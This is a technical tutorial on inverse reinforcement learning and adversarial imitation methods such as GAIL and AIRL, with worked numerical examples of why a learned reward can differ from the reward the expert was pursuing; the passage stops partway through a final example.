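# Inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation from few demonstrations: why learned rewards can differ from what the expert wanted

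## Learning from an expert's demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward an expert was pursuing from a record of what the expert did. Adversarial imitation, a newer and related family of methods, trains a program against a classifier that learns to distinguish the program's behaviour from the expert's, and uses the classifier's output as the reward. Both are forms of imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from examples of someone doing it. Engineers have applied these methods to robots, driving and route planning, and some AI researchers see them as a way for machines to learn what people want. However, a program can behave much like the expert even when its learned reward differs from the expert's.

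### A robot that has to run

A simulated robot with a torso and two legs has to run forward. At each time step it is in a *state* s, which consists of the height and tilt of the torso and the angle and speed of every joint. It takes an *action* a, which here is one torque for each motor. The *dynamics* are the rule, possibly random, that determines the next state from the current state and action. A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s).

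The *reward* is a number attached to each step. For the runner, a natural choice is the distance covered in that step minus a small penalty for effort. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Often a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ. A robot that receives a reward of 1 per step for 1,000 steps has a return of 1,000 without discounting and about 100 with γ = 0.99. States, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor make up a Markov decision process, and reinforcement learning (RL) is the search for a policy with a high expected return, mostly by trial and error.

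All of this assumes that somebody has written down a reward, which is easy enough for running but not for driving. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) points out that a driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb and a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng were both competent drivers, but they did not believe they could specify the weights. They wrote that in practice engineers tweak the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the alternative for robots, in which a human expert scores the robot's attempts or simply shows how to do the task.

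The *expert* is the person or program that produces the demonstrations. A *demonstration*, or trajectory, is the sequence of state-action pairs recorded from one run of the expert. The *true reward* is the reward the expert was pursuing, which the learner never observes. The *learned reward* is whatever reward a method infers or trains on instead.

### Copying the actions, or inferring the reward

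Behavioural cloning (BC) treats each recorded state as an input and the expert's action in that state as its label. Training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible by maximising the sum of log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs. One run of 1,000 steps supplies 1,000 examples. The learner needs no simulator or reward, but a small error can carry the robot into states the expert never visited, where the next error is likely to be larger. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, which introduced the adversarial method GAIL, Ho and Ermon (2016) judged that cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data.

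IRL first looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour scores well, then runs reinforcement learning on that reward to obtain a policy. Because the reward is summed over a whole trajectory, a step that looks harmless but leads to a fall half a second later counts against the policy that took it. The learner must be able to practise in the environment or know its dynamics, and many IRL algorithms repeatedly solve a full reinforcement learning problem while searching for the reward. Ho and Ermon asked why anyone should do this extra work when the aim is usually just to act like the expert.

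One answer is that a reward can often be described far more briefly than the behaviour it produces. A neural network that controls the runner may contain thousands of numbers, while a reward for moving forward with little effort needs only two. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Under such a reward, taking the expert's action in any state and then following the expert's policy must be worth at least as much as taking any other action and then following that policy. They derived three algorithms, two of which assume that the learner knows the expert's whole policy. Of these two, one handles a reward stored as a table and the other a reward built as a weighted sum of features. The third algorithm works from a finite set of trajectories, which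 is the realistic case. Many rewards meet the optimality condition, including a reward of zero everywhere, so Ng and Russell added a preference for rewards that make the expert's policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. With that preference, the search becomes a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently.

### Matching the expert's averages

Abbeel and Ng found a way for a learner to perform nearly as well as the expert without identifying the true reward. They assumed that this reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). For the runner, the features φ might be forward speed, effort and tilt, and w holds their unknown weights. A policy's *feature expectations*, μ, are the discounted sums of each feature along a trajectory, averaged over trajectories. The policy's expected return is therefore w · μ. If the learner's μ is within a distance ε of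 the expert's, their expected returns differ by at most ε for any weights whose absolute values sum to no more than 1.

The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and measures its μ. It then finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on the reward those weights define, and adds that policy to the set. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above ε. Some mixture of the policies in the set then matches the expert's averages to within ε. If the true reward includes a part the features don't capture, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of that part.

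With 15 features, γ = 0.99, a tolerated loss of 10 on a return that cannot exceed 100, and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem guarantees that roughly 19,000 demonstrated trajectories are enough. The experiments needed far fewer. On a 128 by 128 grid with rewards attached to blocks of cells, a few trajectories brought the learner close to the expert's return. A method that copied the expert's action in states it had seen and acted at random elsewhere needed many more. The learner had only 64 weights to estimate, while the copying method had to learn an action for each of 16,384 cells. In a driving simulator, one of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from careful to deliberately hitting other cars, and each time the algorithm produced a policy with a recognisably similar style.

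### Better plans are exponentially more likely

Matching averages leaves a choice open, since many policies, and many mixtures of policies, can share the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled it with a principle from statistics: among all the distributions over paths that match the expert's feature averages, take the one with the greatest entropy, the one that adds no further preferences of its own. When the dynamics involve no chance, that distribution has a simple form,

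P(path) ∝ exp(total reward of the path).

Two paths with equal reward are equally likely. A path with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely, and a path with two more units is about 7.4 times as likely. The expert in this model makes mistakes, but rarely ones that lose a lot of reward. To fit the weights, the algorithm compares the average features of the model's paths with those of the expert's paths, and raises the weight of any feature that the expert's paths contain more of. At the optimum the averages match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about the return still holds.

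The model of Ziebart and colleagues applies the exponential to whole paths. Earlier probabilistic models applied it to each action separately, scoring the action by the best route that follows. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, one direct and two that share a first road and then split. Their model gives each route a probability of one third, whereas the earlier models give the direct route one half and the others a quarter each, only because those two share a first road.

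The data covered over 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The model was trained on a fifth of the usable trips. On average, its most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver had taken, compared with 72.4 per cent when always predicting the fastest route. This was only a small improvement on the action-by-action model, which scored 77.3 per cent.

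A later version, maximum *causal* entropy IRL, handles dynamics with chance in them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the repair. The entropy of whole paths also includes the randomness of the environment, which biases the model towards risky behaviour, so the causal version counts only the randomness in the expert's choices. It can then state the assumption for single actions,

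π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)),

where Q(s,a) is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of everything that may follow, including a bonus for keeping one's choices random. An action is exponentially more likely the better it is, with the future counted in. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this the most popular formulation of IRL, and Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from it.

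### Counting where a policy goes

GAIL does without hand-picked features. In their place it uses the *occupancy measure*, which records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state-action pair:

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s).

In a simplified example, the robot has two states, upright and leaning, and two actions, push and hold. We record two runs of three steps each. With γ = 0.9, the steps in each run have weights 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

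| | Step 0 (weight 1) | Step 1 (weight 0.9) | Step 2 (weight 0.81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | upright, push | leaning, hold | upright, push |
| Run B | upright, push | upright, hold | leaning, hold |

The pair (upright, push) totals 1.81 in run A and 1 in run B, an average of 1.405. The pair (upright, hold) averages 0.45, and (leaning, hold) averages 0.855. These three averages estimate the occupancy measure, and we can use them to compute the average return for any reward. If pushing while upright earns 2, holding while leaning earns 1 and everything else earns nothing, the average return is 2 × 1.405 + 0.855 = 3.665. Computing it directly from the two runs gives the same result. The averages also give the policy. When upright, the expert pushes with probability 1.405 / (1.405 + 0.45), or about 76 per cent.

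Ho and Ermon rely on an earlier theorem that each valid occupancy measure belongs to only one policy. A learner that reproduced the expert's occupancy measure perfectly would therefore have the expert's policy and the expert's return under every possible reward. But with a handful of demonstrations, the estimated occupancy measure is zero for many state-action pairs, most of them only because they happened not to occur in the recorded demonstrations.

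### What counts as success

A learner might reproduce the expert's actions, achieve the expert's return, or recover the expert's reward, and it can succeed at one of these without succeeding at another. A runner trained by behavioral cloning may match the expert's actions in nearly every recorded state and still fall after two seconds, earning a very low return. Another learner may find a different gait that is just as fast and takes the same effort, so it achieves the expert's return while taking few of the expert's actions.

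A learned policy can earn a return close to the expert's even when the learned reward differs from the expert's. Abbeel and Ng say that their guarantee rests on matching feature expectations and that their algorithm may never find the true reward. One of their driving styles was to stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars. The learned policy did this, with a reward weight of 0.81 on the middle lane. The driver was meant to be indifferent to collisions, but the learned weight on them was 0.0094, which taken by itself slightly favours them.

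The difference matters when the environment changes. If the runner is on a slope, or one leg is made heavier, the expert's old torques no longer produce a run. A policy that equalled the expert's return on flat ground doesn't help either, because it is suited to flat ground. A learner that has the true reward can use reinforcement learning again to find a new gait. Similarly, Ziebart and colleagues note that a model of drivers' turn-by-turn habits needs separate probabilities for every destination and every road closure, whereas one set of weights on road features works for all of them. Google Maps has since applied IRL to 110 million trips, using a reward with 360 million parameters, and Rawat and Rust report that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

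Economists want to know people's preferences for the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation in the rate, so nobody could tell from past behaviour alone what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated what car owners value and then computed their choices under untried tax rates. Such predictions depend on the inferred reward being right, and a wrong reward can fit the old behaviour perfectly.

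This is also why IRL interests people who want AI systems to learn human goals. Nobody can write down a full reward for human welfare, just as Abbeel and Ng could not write one for good driving, but people show what they care about through their everyday behavior. Stuart Russell, co-author of the 2000 paper, has proposed that machines might learn human values by observing people. An AI system that only copied actions would have little guidance in situations its examples did not cover. A system that pursued a learned reward could act competently in those situations, but if the reward were slightly wrong, it would use that competence to pursue the wrong goal.

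### Why the expert is usually a program

When the demonstrators are human, it is hard to tell whether the learning has worked. Abbeel and Ng could not report a return for their driving policies because nobody had specified a true reward for the five driving styles. Instead, they compared feature averages and judged by eye how closely the policies resembled the demonstrations.

Most later comparisons use MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies. Its standard tasks include a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "half-cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each task has a reward written in code, typically forward progress minus effort, with a bonus in some tasks for staying upright. Experimenters train a policy on that reward with ordinary reinforcement learning and call it the expert. They record a few of its runs and give the learner the state-action pairs but not the reward. They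 then use the same reward to score both the learner's policy and the expert's.

The expert's "intent" here is a known reward formula, which no human demonstrator can provide, and researchers can generate any number of demonstrations. But the score measures the policy's return, so testing the learned reward takes a further step. For example, researchers can change the robot's body, train a new policy on the learned reward, and score that policy with the original formula, which was hidden from the learner.

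## How GAIL learns a policy from demonstrations

GAIL takes its reward from a classifier, the *discriminator*, which estimates whether a state-action pair came from the expert or the learner. Ho and Ermon arrived at this method by starting with maximum causal entropy IRL and asking what policy a learner ends up with if it infers a reward and then runs reinforcement learning on it. Their answer let them train that policy directly. It also explains why GAIL's training signal is a poor guide to what the expert wanted.

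### The policy at the end of IRL

Ho and Ermon work with a *cost* c(s,a), which is a reward with its sign flipped. Their IRL step solves

maximise over c: −ψ(c) + min over π of ( E_π[c] − H(π) ) − E_expert[c].

Here E_π[c] is the expected total discounted cost of policy π, and H(π) is its causal entropy, which measures how random its choices are. The middle term is the lowest cost any policy can achieve under c, with a bonus for randomness. Subtracting the expert's cost leaves a quantity that is large when the expert's cost is low and the cost of all other policies is high. ψ is a *regulariser*, a penalty on some cost functions. Ho and Ermon need one because they let the cost function assign any number to each state-action pair, and a function this flexible would overfit a finite set of demonstrations.

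The reinforcement learning step then finds the policy that minimises E_π[c] − H(π) for the cost just found. Ho and Ermon proved that the two steps together yield the same policy as a single problem:

minimise over π: ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_expert) − H(π),

where ρ is the occupancy measure. The function ψ* is the *convex conjugate* of ψ. To compute it, take the difference between the learner's and the expert's visits to each pair, multiply by the cost of the pair, add up, subtract the penalty ψ(c), and choose the c that makes the result largest. So ψ* measures the mismatch between two occupancy measures by the worst extra cost that the learner could pay compared with the expert, after the penalty.

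The two routes solve the same game. One player picks a cost function to make the learner's expected cost exceed the expert's. The other picks the learner's policy to keep that cost low while keeping its choices random. In IRL followed by reinforcement learning, the cost player moves first, and in the single problem the policy player does. The order makes no difference here, although it does in many games. Any mixture of two valid occupancy measures is also valid, and the payoff is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the cost function. Under these conditions, a standard theorem guarantees a *saddle point*, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. The entropy term ensures that only one policy fits that point, so both routes lead to the same policy.

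The case with a constant penalty is easier to picture. The single problem is then to choose the most random policy among all those whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. Only one policy qualifies, so the choice is trivial, but the form of the problem is useful. A standard way to solve a constrained problem is to attach an adjustable cost to each constraint. Here, the cost of a state-action pair rises if the learner visits it more often than the expert does and falls if the learner visits it less often. The costs stop changing once the visits match. These are the costs c(s,a), which is why Ho and Ermon call the cost a *dual variable*. They add that the older IRL algorithms adjust the costs in the same way through repeated rounds of reinforcement learning. The costs only have to keep the learner at the expert's behaviour, so they need not equal the costs the expert had in mind.

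### A penalty that produces a classifier

A constant penalty is impractical because it requires the learner to match the demonstrations exactly. With only a few demonstrations, the learner would not be allowed to visit any state-action pair missing from them.

At the other extreme, the designer can allow only costs that are weighted sums of a few features, by putting an infinite penalty on all others. The mismatch is then the distance between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations, and the problem becomes Abbeel and Ng's method with an entropy bonus. This works in large environments, but if no weighted sum of the features explains what the expert does, a learner can match every feature average and still behave differently.

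Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that allows almost any cost and adapts to the data. In terms of the reward r = −c, theirs is the average over the expert's pairs of

r − ln(1 − e^(−r)),

and it is infinite if the reward is zero or negative anywhere. The penalty climbs steeply as the reward on the expert's pairs approaches zero and gently as the reward grows. At r = 0.1 it is 2.45, at r = 3 it is 3.05, and it is lowest, at 1.39, when r = ln 2, or about 0.69. Penalties on the learned reward have remained a common ingredient of adversarial imitation, and *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) studies how they can speed up convergence from finite demonstrations.

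Now write the reward as r = −ln(1 − D), where D lies between 0 and 1. Every positive reward corresponds to exactly one D. The penalty becomes r − ln D, its r cancels the expert's share of the extra cost, and the mismatch becomes

maximum over D of: E_expert[ln D] + E_π[ln(1 − D)].

This is the usual score for a binary classifier, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to the correct labels. D is the probability it assigns to the label "expert". Finding the cost that best distinguishes the learner from the expert is now the same as training a discriminator.

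Here, D is always the probability that a pair came from the expert, so the cost is ln(1 − D) and the reward is −ln(1 − D), as in Santana. In the original GAIL paper, D is instead the probability that the pair came from the learner, so the cost is ln D.

For each pair, the best possible discriminator has

D = ρ_expert / (ρ_expert + ρ_π).

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) gives the same formula for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a program that generates images against a discriminator that compares them with real ones. Substituting this D into the score gives twice the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between the learner's and expert's occupancy measures, minus a constant. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences of the two measures from their equal mixture, where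 KL(P‖Q) is the average of ln(P/Q) over samples from P. It is zero only when the two measures are equal, and it never exceeds ln 2. GAIL looks for the policy that minimises this divergence, with an optional entropy bonus of weight λ.

### The training loop

The algorithm starts with a policy, a discriminator and a fixed set of expert pairs. Each round has four steps.

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record its state-action pairs.
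2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, to raise ln D on the expert's pairs and ln(1 − D) on the learner's.
3. Compute the reward −ln(1 − D) for each of the learner's pairs, and add up the discounted rewards from each step onwards.
4. Adjust the policy to make actions with high totals more probable.

The totals in step 3 give GAIL the same advantage over behavioural cloning that IRL has, and they guide the policy even in states that the expert's demonstrations don't include.

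In an image GAN, the generator's output goes directly into the discriminator, so the discriminator's gradient gives the direction in which to change that output. GAIL has a simulator between the policy and the discriminator that it cannot differentiate, so it uses the discriminator's output as a reward and learns by trial and error. For step 4, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far the policy can move in one step. The limit matters because the totals come from samples and are noisy.

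GAIL can learn from few demonstrations, but the learner has to interact with the environment many times. On the half-cheetah task, the smallest dataset had four trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each, or roughly 200 expert pairs. The learner generated 50,000 pairs in each of 500 rounds, 25 million in all, and on the humanoid task it generated 75 million. TRPO had needed a comparable number to train the experts from the true reward. Ho and Ermon thought that starting from a cloned policy would speed up learning considerably. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents and found very little gain in most environments. The cloned policy usually got worse within the first few updates, because the networks guiding it, including the discriminator, were still random.

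The same loop can train language models. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the policy and the discriminator both start as copies of a pretrained language model. The reward is ln(1 + e^h), where h is the discriminator's raw output, which equals −ln(1 − D). A penalty keeps the policy close to the pretrained model. Mixing GAIL with ordinary training on the example texts considerably improved results for summarising news articles, but was unnecessary for school mathematics problems.

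### One state, two actions

Suppose there is only one state, and the only choice is to go left or right. The expert goes left 75 per cent of the time, and the learner currently goes left 50 per cent of the time. The best discriminator gives D = 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6 for left and D = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3 for right. The rewards −ln(1 − D) are 0.92 for left and 0.41 for right, so the next policy step makes left more probable.

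| Learner goes left | D for left | D for right | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 75% (same as the expert) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

When the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 for both actions and both earn a reward of 0.69. If the learner overshoots and chooses left 90 per cent of the time, right earns about twice as much as left, although the expert still prefers left by three to one. The reward reflects where the learner currently differs from the expert, so it changes as the learner changes.

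The learned rewards are therefore poorly suited to being saved and reused, because a new learner trained on any one row of them would not reproduce the expert's 75 per cent. With the rewards in the top row, it would always go left. With those in the middle row, it would have no reason to prefer either action, and with those in the bottom row, it would always go right.

The value 0.69 is ln 2, the reward at which Ho and Ermon's penalty is lowest. Once the learner visits each state-action pair as often as the expert does, every cost function gives the two the same expected cost. Only the penalty then affects the choice of reward, so the chosen reward is ln 2 for every pair the expert visits.

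There is an apparent conflict here with the earlier theory, in which the prices *do* carry a preference. The entropy bonus resolves it. A learner with a bonus of weight λ drifts towards random choices, and the reward has to hold it back. In the one-state example it comes to rest when the reward for left exceeds the reward for right by

λ × ln(probability of left / probability of right).

With λ = 1 and a constant penalty, the learner would settle at 75 per cent with a gap of ln 3, or 1.10. With GAIL's penalty and the same λ, it settles at about 59 per cent with a gap of 0.35, so the reward keeps some of the preference, but the imitation is worse. But Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task except Reacher, a simple arm that reaches for a target, where they also tried 0.001 and 0.01. At λ = 0.001, the gap in the one-state example would be about 0.001. As people run GAIL in practice, the reward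 would therefore keep almost none of the expert's preference at the end of an ideal run.

The reward can also become uninformative for the opposite reason. If the discriminator separates learner from expert perfectly, D is 0 on every pair the learner visits, and all those pairs earn zero reward. Arjovsky and Bottou studied the same problem in image GANs. When they trained a new discriminator against a fixed generator, the generator's gradients shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude within 4,000 steps. GAIL uses the discriminator's value rather than its gradient, but a reward of zero everywhere doesn't show the policy how to improve either. The reward is useful between these extremes, when the discriminator can tell learner from expert only some of the time.

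### What the discriminator's output means

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, a close relative of GAIL designed to recover a reusable reward. The paper does not count GAIL as an IRL algorithm that seeks to recover rewards, because at the optimum GAIL's discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action (the middle row of the table), which leaves no reward to extract. *f-IRL* (2020) gives the same reason for GAIL and several related methods. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) likewise treats GAIL as a way of matching occupancy measures, not of recovering a reward.

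Strictly, this argument is about an ideal end point, with a perfect discriminator and a learner that has matched the expert. Real training stops earlier, with a discriminator whose output still varies. To interpret that output it helps to convert D to its *logit*, h = ln D − ln(1 − D). Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, point out that for the best discriminator

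h = ln( ρ_expert / ρ_π ).

A D of 0.6 therefore means that the expert visits the pair 1.5 times as often as the learner does, and a D of 1/3 means half as often. A high value might mark something the expert was aiming for, a pair on the way to the expert's goal, or a pair that this learner hasn't yet managed to reach. If the learner already reaches the goal as often as the expert does, the goal has h = 0.

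*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) trained GAIL on an expert program's play in Klask, a table-top game in which two players steer magnetic pegs to knock a ball into a goal. It then measured how the trained discriminator's output changed with the distance between peg and ball. The output ranked the distances in perfect order, and the expert's own reward included a term for that distance. But the output varied only within a narrow range, and the learner played poorly.

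The discriminator's loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.693 (ln 2) of a discriminator that always outputs 0.5. The discriminator had missed most of the difference between learner and expert, but someone who looked only at the loss might have concluded that the learner had almost matched the expert. The researchers suggest using such probes to find terms for a hand-written reward, even where the discriminator is too weak to train a policy. They are cautious about what their own probe shows, because the discriminator may have separated expert from learner by the size of their actions alone.

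### Other rewards from the same discriminator

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) splits adversarial imitation into two steps. The discriminator estimates the ratio of expert visits to learner visits, and then a formula turns that ratio into a reward. GAIL uses −ln(1 − D). Two other common formulas are ln D and AIRL's ln D − ln(1 − D). The table gives their values in the one-state example when the learner goes left half the time, where M is the half-and-half mixture of expert and learner.

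| Reward | Left | Right | Both actions, at a match | Divergence it minimises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.69 | Jensen-Shannon |
| ln D | −0.51 | −1.10 | −0.69 | KL(M‖expert) |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | 0.41 | −0.69 | 0 | KL(learner‖expert) |

The last column assumes the best possible discriminator and episodes of equal length. When episodes can end early, the sign of the reward also affects what the policy learns. All three formulas give left the higher reward here, but they give every action the same reward once the policy matches the expert, so changing the formula does not by itself recover the expert's preferences. AIRL also changes the structure of the discriminator.

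AIRL's formula is the logit h, and its average over the learner's pairs equals −KL(learner‖expert). This divergence is infinite if the learner does something the expert never does, but stays fairly small if the learner only leaves out some of the expert's behaviour. The Jensen-Shannon divergence penalizes both errors equally and is always finite.

The formula ln D has a more confusing history. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a step on it reduces KL(learner‖expert) minus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and they thought the minus sign looked like a fault, since that term pushes learner and expert apart. Later, *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020) found that training on ln D approximately minimises KL(M‖expert). The two results agree. Writing out the definitions gives

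KL(learner‖expert) − 2 × Jensen-Shannon = 2 × KL(M‖expert).

In the one-state example, both sides equal 0.076. The right-hand side can't be negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so a match is still the goal despite the minus sign. Arjovsky and Bottou's other criticism, that updates on ln D become very noisy when the discriminator is nearly perfect, still applies.

Two papers also describe GAIL's reward in opposite ways. Ghasemipour and colleagues write that it only discourages the learner from visiting pairs more often than the expert does, while Chirra and colleagues write that it only encourages the learner to visit pairs it has visited less often than the expert has. The disagreement probably comes from the two conventions for D. Ghasemipour and colleagues define D as the expert's probability but give the reward as ln D, which levels off at zero for under-visited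 pairs. With D defined this way, Ho and Ermon's derivation gives −ln(1 − D), which levels off at zero for over-visited pairs and keeps growing for under-visited ones, as Chirra and colleagues' description suggests.

Ghasemipour and colleagues proposed a fourth formula, FAIRL, −h·e^h, to minimise the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(expert‖learner). In the one-state example it gives −0.61 for left and 0.35 for right, so a policy step would move the learner away from the expert's mix. They interpret this as the learner first spreading out beyond the expert's behaviour and then closing in on it. In their own MuJoCo tests, FAIRL did about as well as AIRL. Orsini and colleagues found it much worse than the other three formulas and suspected that the cause was the exponential, which can produce enormous rewards.

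Which of the other formulas works best seems to depend on the expert. Orsini and colleagues compared them on ten tasks, eight with demonstrations from a trained program and two from people operating a simulated hand. When an explicit state marked the end of an episode, AIRL's formula did best with the programs' demonstrations, and ln D was only slightly behind. On the two human tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, −ln(1 − D) did best. The people had decided when to stop, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so the learner may have been unable to match the demonstrations exactly. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a divergence that stays finite works better in this situation, but they caution against drawing general conclusions from two tasks.

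Chirra and colleagues searched directly for a reward formula instead of deriving one from the theory of divergences. A large language model combined and altered existing formulas, written as code. For each candidate, they trained a policy to convergence and measured the distance between its behaviour and the expert's. The search used only a small version of Space Invaders, yet the winning formula beat all four hand-designed ones overall on other games and on MuJoCo tasks. The search selected this formula because policies trained on it behaved like the expert, and never compared any candidate's rewards with the expert's true reward.

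## Why many different rewards explain the same behaviour

At the end of an ideal GAIL run, every state-action pair that the expert visits earns the same reward. A constant reward is also the simplest example of why IRL is ambiguous. If every action earns 1, all policies have the same return, so the expert's policy is optimal, but so is every other policy, including one that falls over. Longer recordings of the expert cannot rule out a constant reward, and Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that new environments cannot either, because all behaviour is optimal there too.

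Rewards can be ambiguous in two ways. The first is only a difference of units. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same optimal policies in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The second arises when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the learner watched the expert but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. This second kind matters for learning what the expert wanted, and it remains even if the learner has unlimited demonstrations and knows the expert's policy exactly.

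### Bonuses that cancel out

Engineers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, but a bonus can change which policy is best. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 per step and earns 100 at its goal. If we add a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. The bicycle then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, so it earns more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal without penalising it for driving away, and it rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

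The repair is to take the bonus back when the bicycle retreats. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for going from s to s′. This is *reward shaping* in the strict sense. Over a whole trajectory, each potential that one step adds is subtracted by the next, and with discounting only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. All policies that start in the same state therefore gain or lose the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the best action there stays the best.

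In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding the discounted change in a function of the state to the reward, called potential-based shaping, doesn't change which policies are optimal. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change except rescaling can produce a worse policy in some environment. They wanted to help engineers choose safe bonuses, but the theorem also reveals a problem for IRL, because a learner that only sees the expert's behaviour can't tell a reward from any shaped version of it.

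### One free number for every state

The theorem of 1999 describes changes that are safe whatever the dynamics. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which rewards fit a given policy when the dynamics are fixed and known. They assumed an expert of the maximum causal entropy type, who prefers better actions but keeps some randomness, with λ as the weight on that randomness. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and choose any function v of the states. Then

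f(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

is a reward that yields π, where the expectation is over the next state s′ after taking action a in s. Every reward that yields π has this form.

To check this, suppose v(s) is the value of being in state s, counting future reward and the bonus for randomness. The long-run value Q(s,a) of an action is then f(s,a) + γE[v(s′)]. Substituting the formula for f cancels the expectation and leaves λ ln π(a|s) + v(s). Under the entropy model, an action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/λ). Since v(s) is the same for all actions in s, it cancels when the probabilities are normalised, leaving exactly π(a|s). The value of the state also comes out as v(s), as we supposed.

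The expert's choices show how much better one action is than another in the long run, but not how much of the difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from the states that follow. Cao and colleagues consider separating the two the fundamental difficulty of IRL.

With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The remaining n free numbers are the values v(s), one per state. On a grid of 16,384 cells, like the one Abbeel and Ng used, a reward with a separate entry for each cell and action would still have 16,384 free numbers even if the policy were known exactly.

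Even more rewards can explain the behaviour of an expert who never makes mistakes. If such an expert always takes one particular action in each state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the others explains the behaviour. We can also change each of these numbers slightly and independently without making any other action better. Randomness in the expert's choices helps because it shows how strongly the expert prefers one action to another. It also rules out a constant reward, under which an expert with this randomness would choose all actions equally often. However, the learner has to know λ, since doubling both λ and the reward gives the same policy.

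### Two rewards for one policy

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two buttons, "stay" and "move". The expert presses "move" in A 80 per cent of the time and "stay" in B 80 per cent of the time. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

With v = 0 in both states, the formula gives f = ln π. We can call this the habit reward, because each button's reward depends on how often the expert presses it. With v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 10, the formula gives a different reward, which we can call the deposit reward.

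| | Habit reward | Deposit reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Stay" in A | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| "Move" in A | −0.22 | −9.22 |
| "Stay" in B | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| "Move" in B | −1.61 | 8.39 |

Both rewards fit the expert perfectly, although the deposit reward in the second column could make the expert appear to hate going to B and love leaving it. The deposit reward takes the habit reward, subtracts 9 on entering B, adds 1 for each step spent there, and adds 10 on leaving. With γ = 0.9, the additions are together worth exactly 9 at the moment of entry, however long the stay, so they cancel the subtraction and behaviour doesn't change. In A, pressing "move" is worth −9.22 + 0.9 × 10 = −0.22 in the long run and pressing "stay" is worth −1.61. Since e^(−0.22) = 0.8 and e^(−1.61) = 0.2, the expert moves 80 per cent of the time. In B, the values are 9.78 for "stay" and 8.39 for "move", so the expert stays 80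 per cent of the time.

We now swap what the two buttons do in A, so that "stay" takes the agent to B and "move" keeps it in A. We leave the rewards unchanged and compute the new policy for each.

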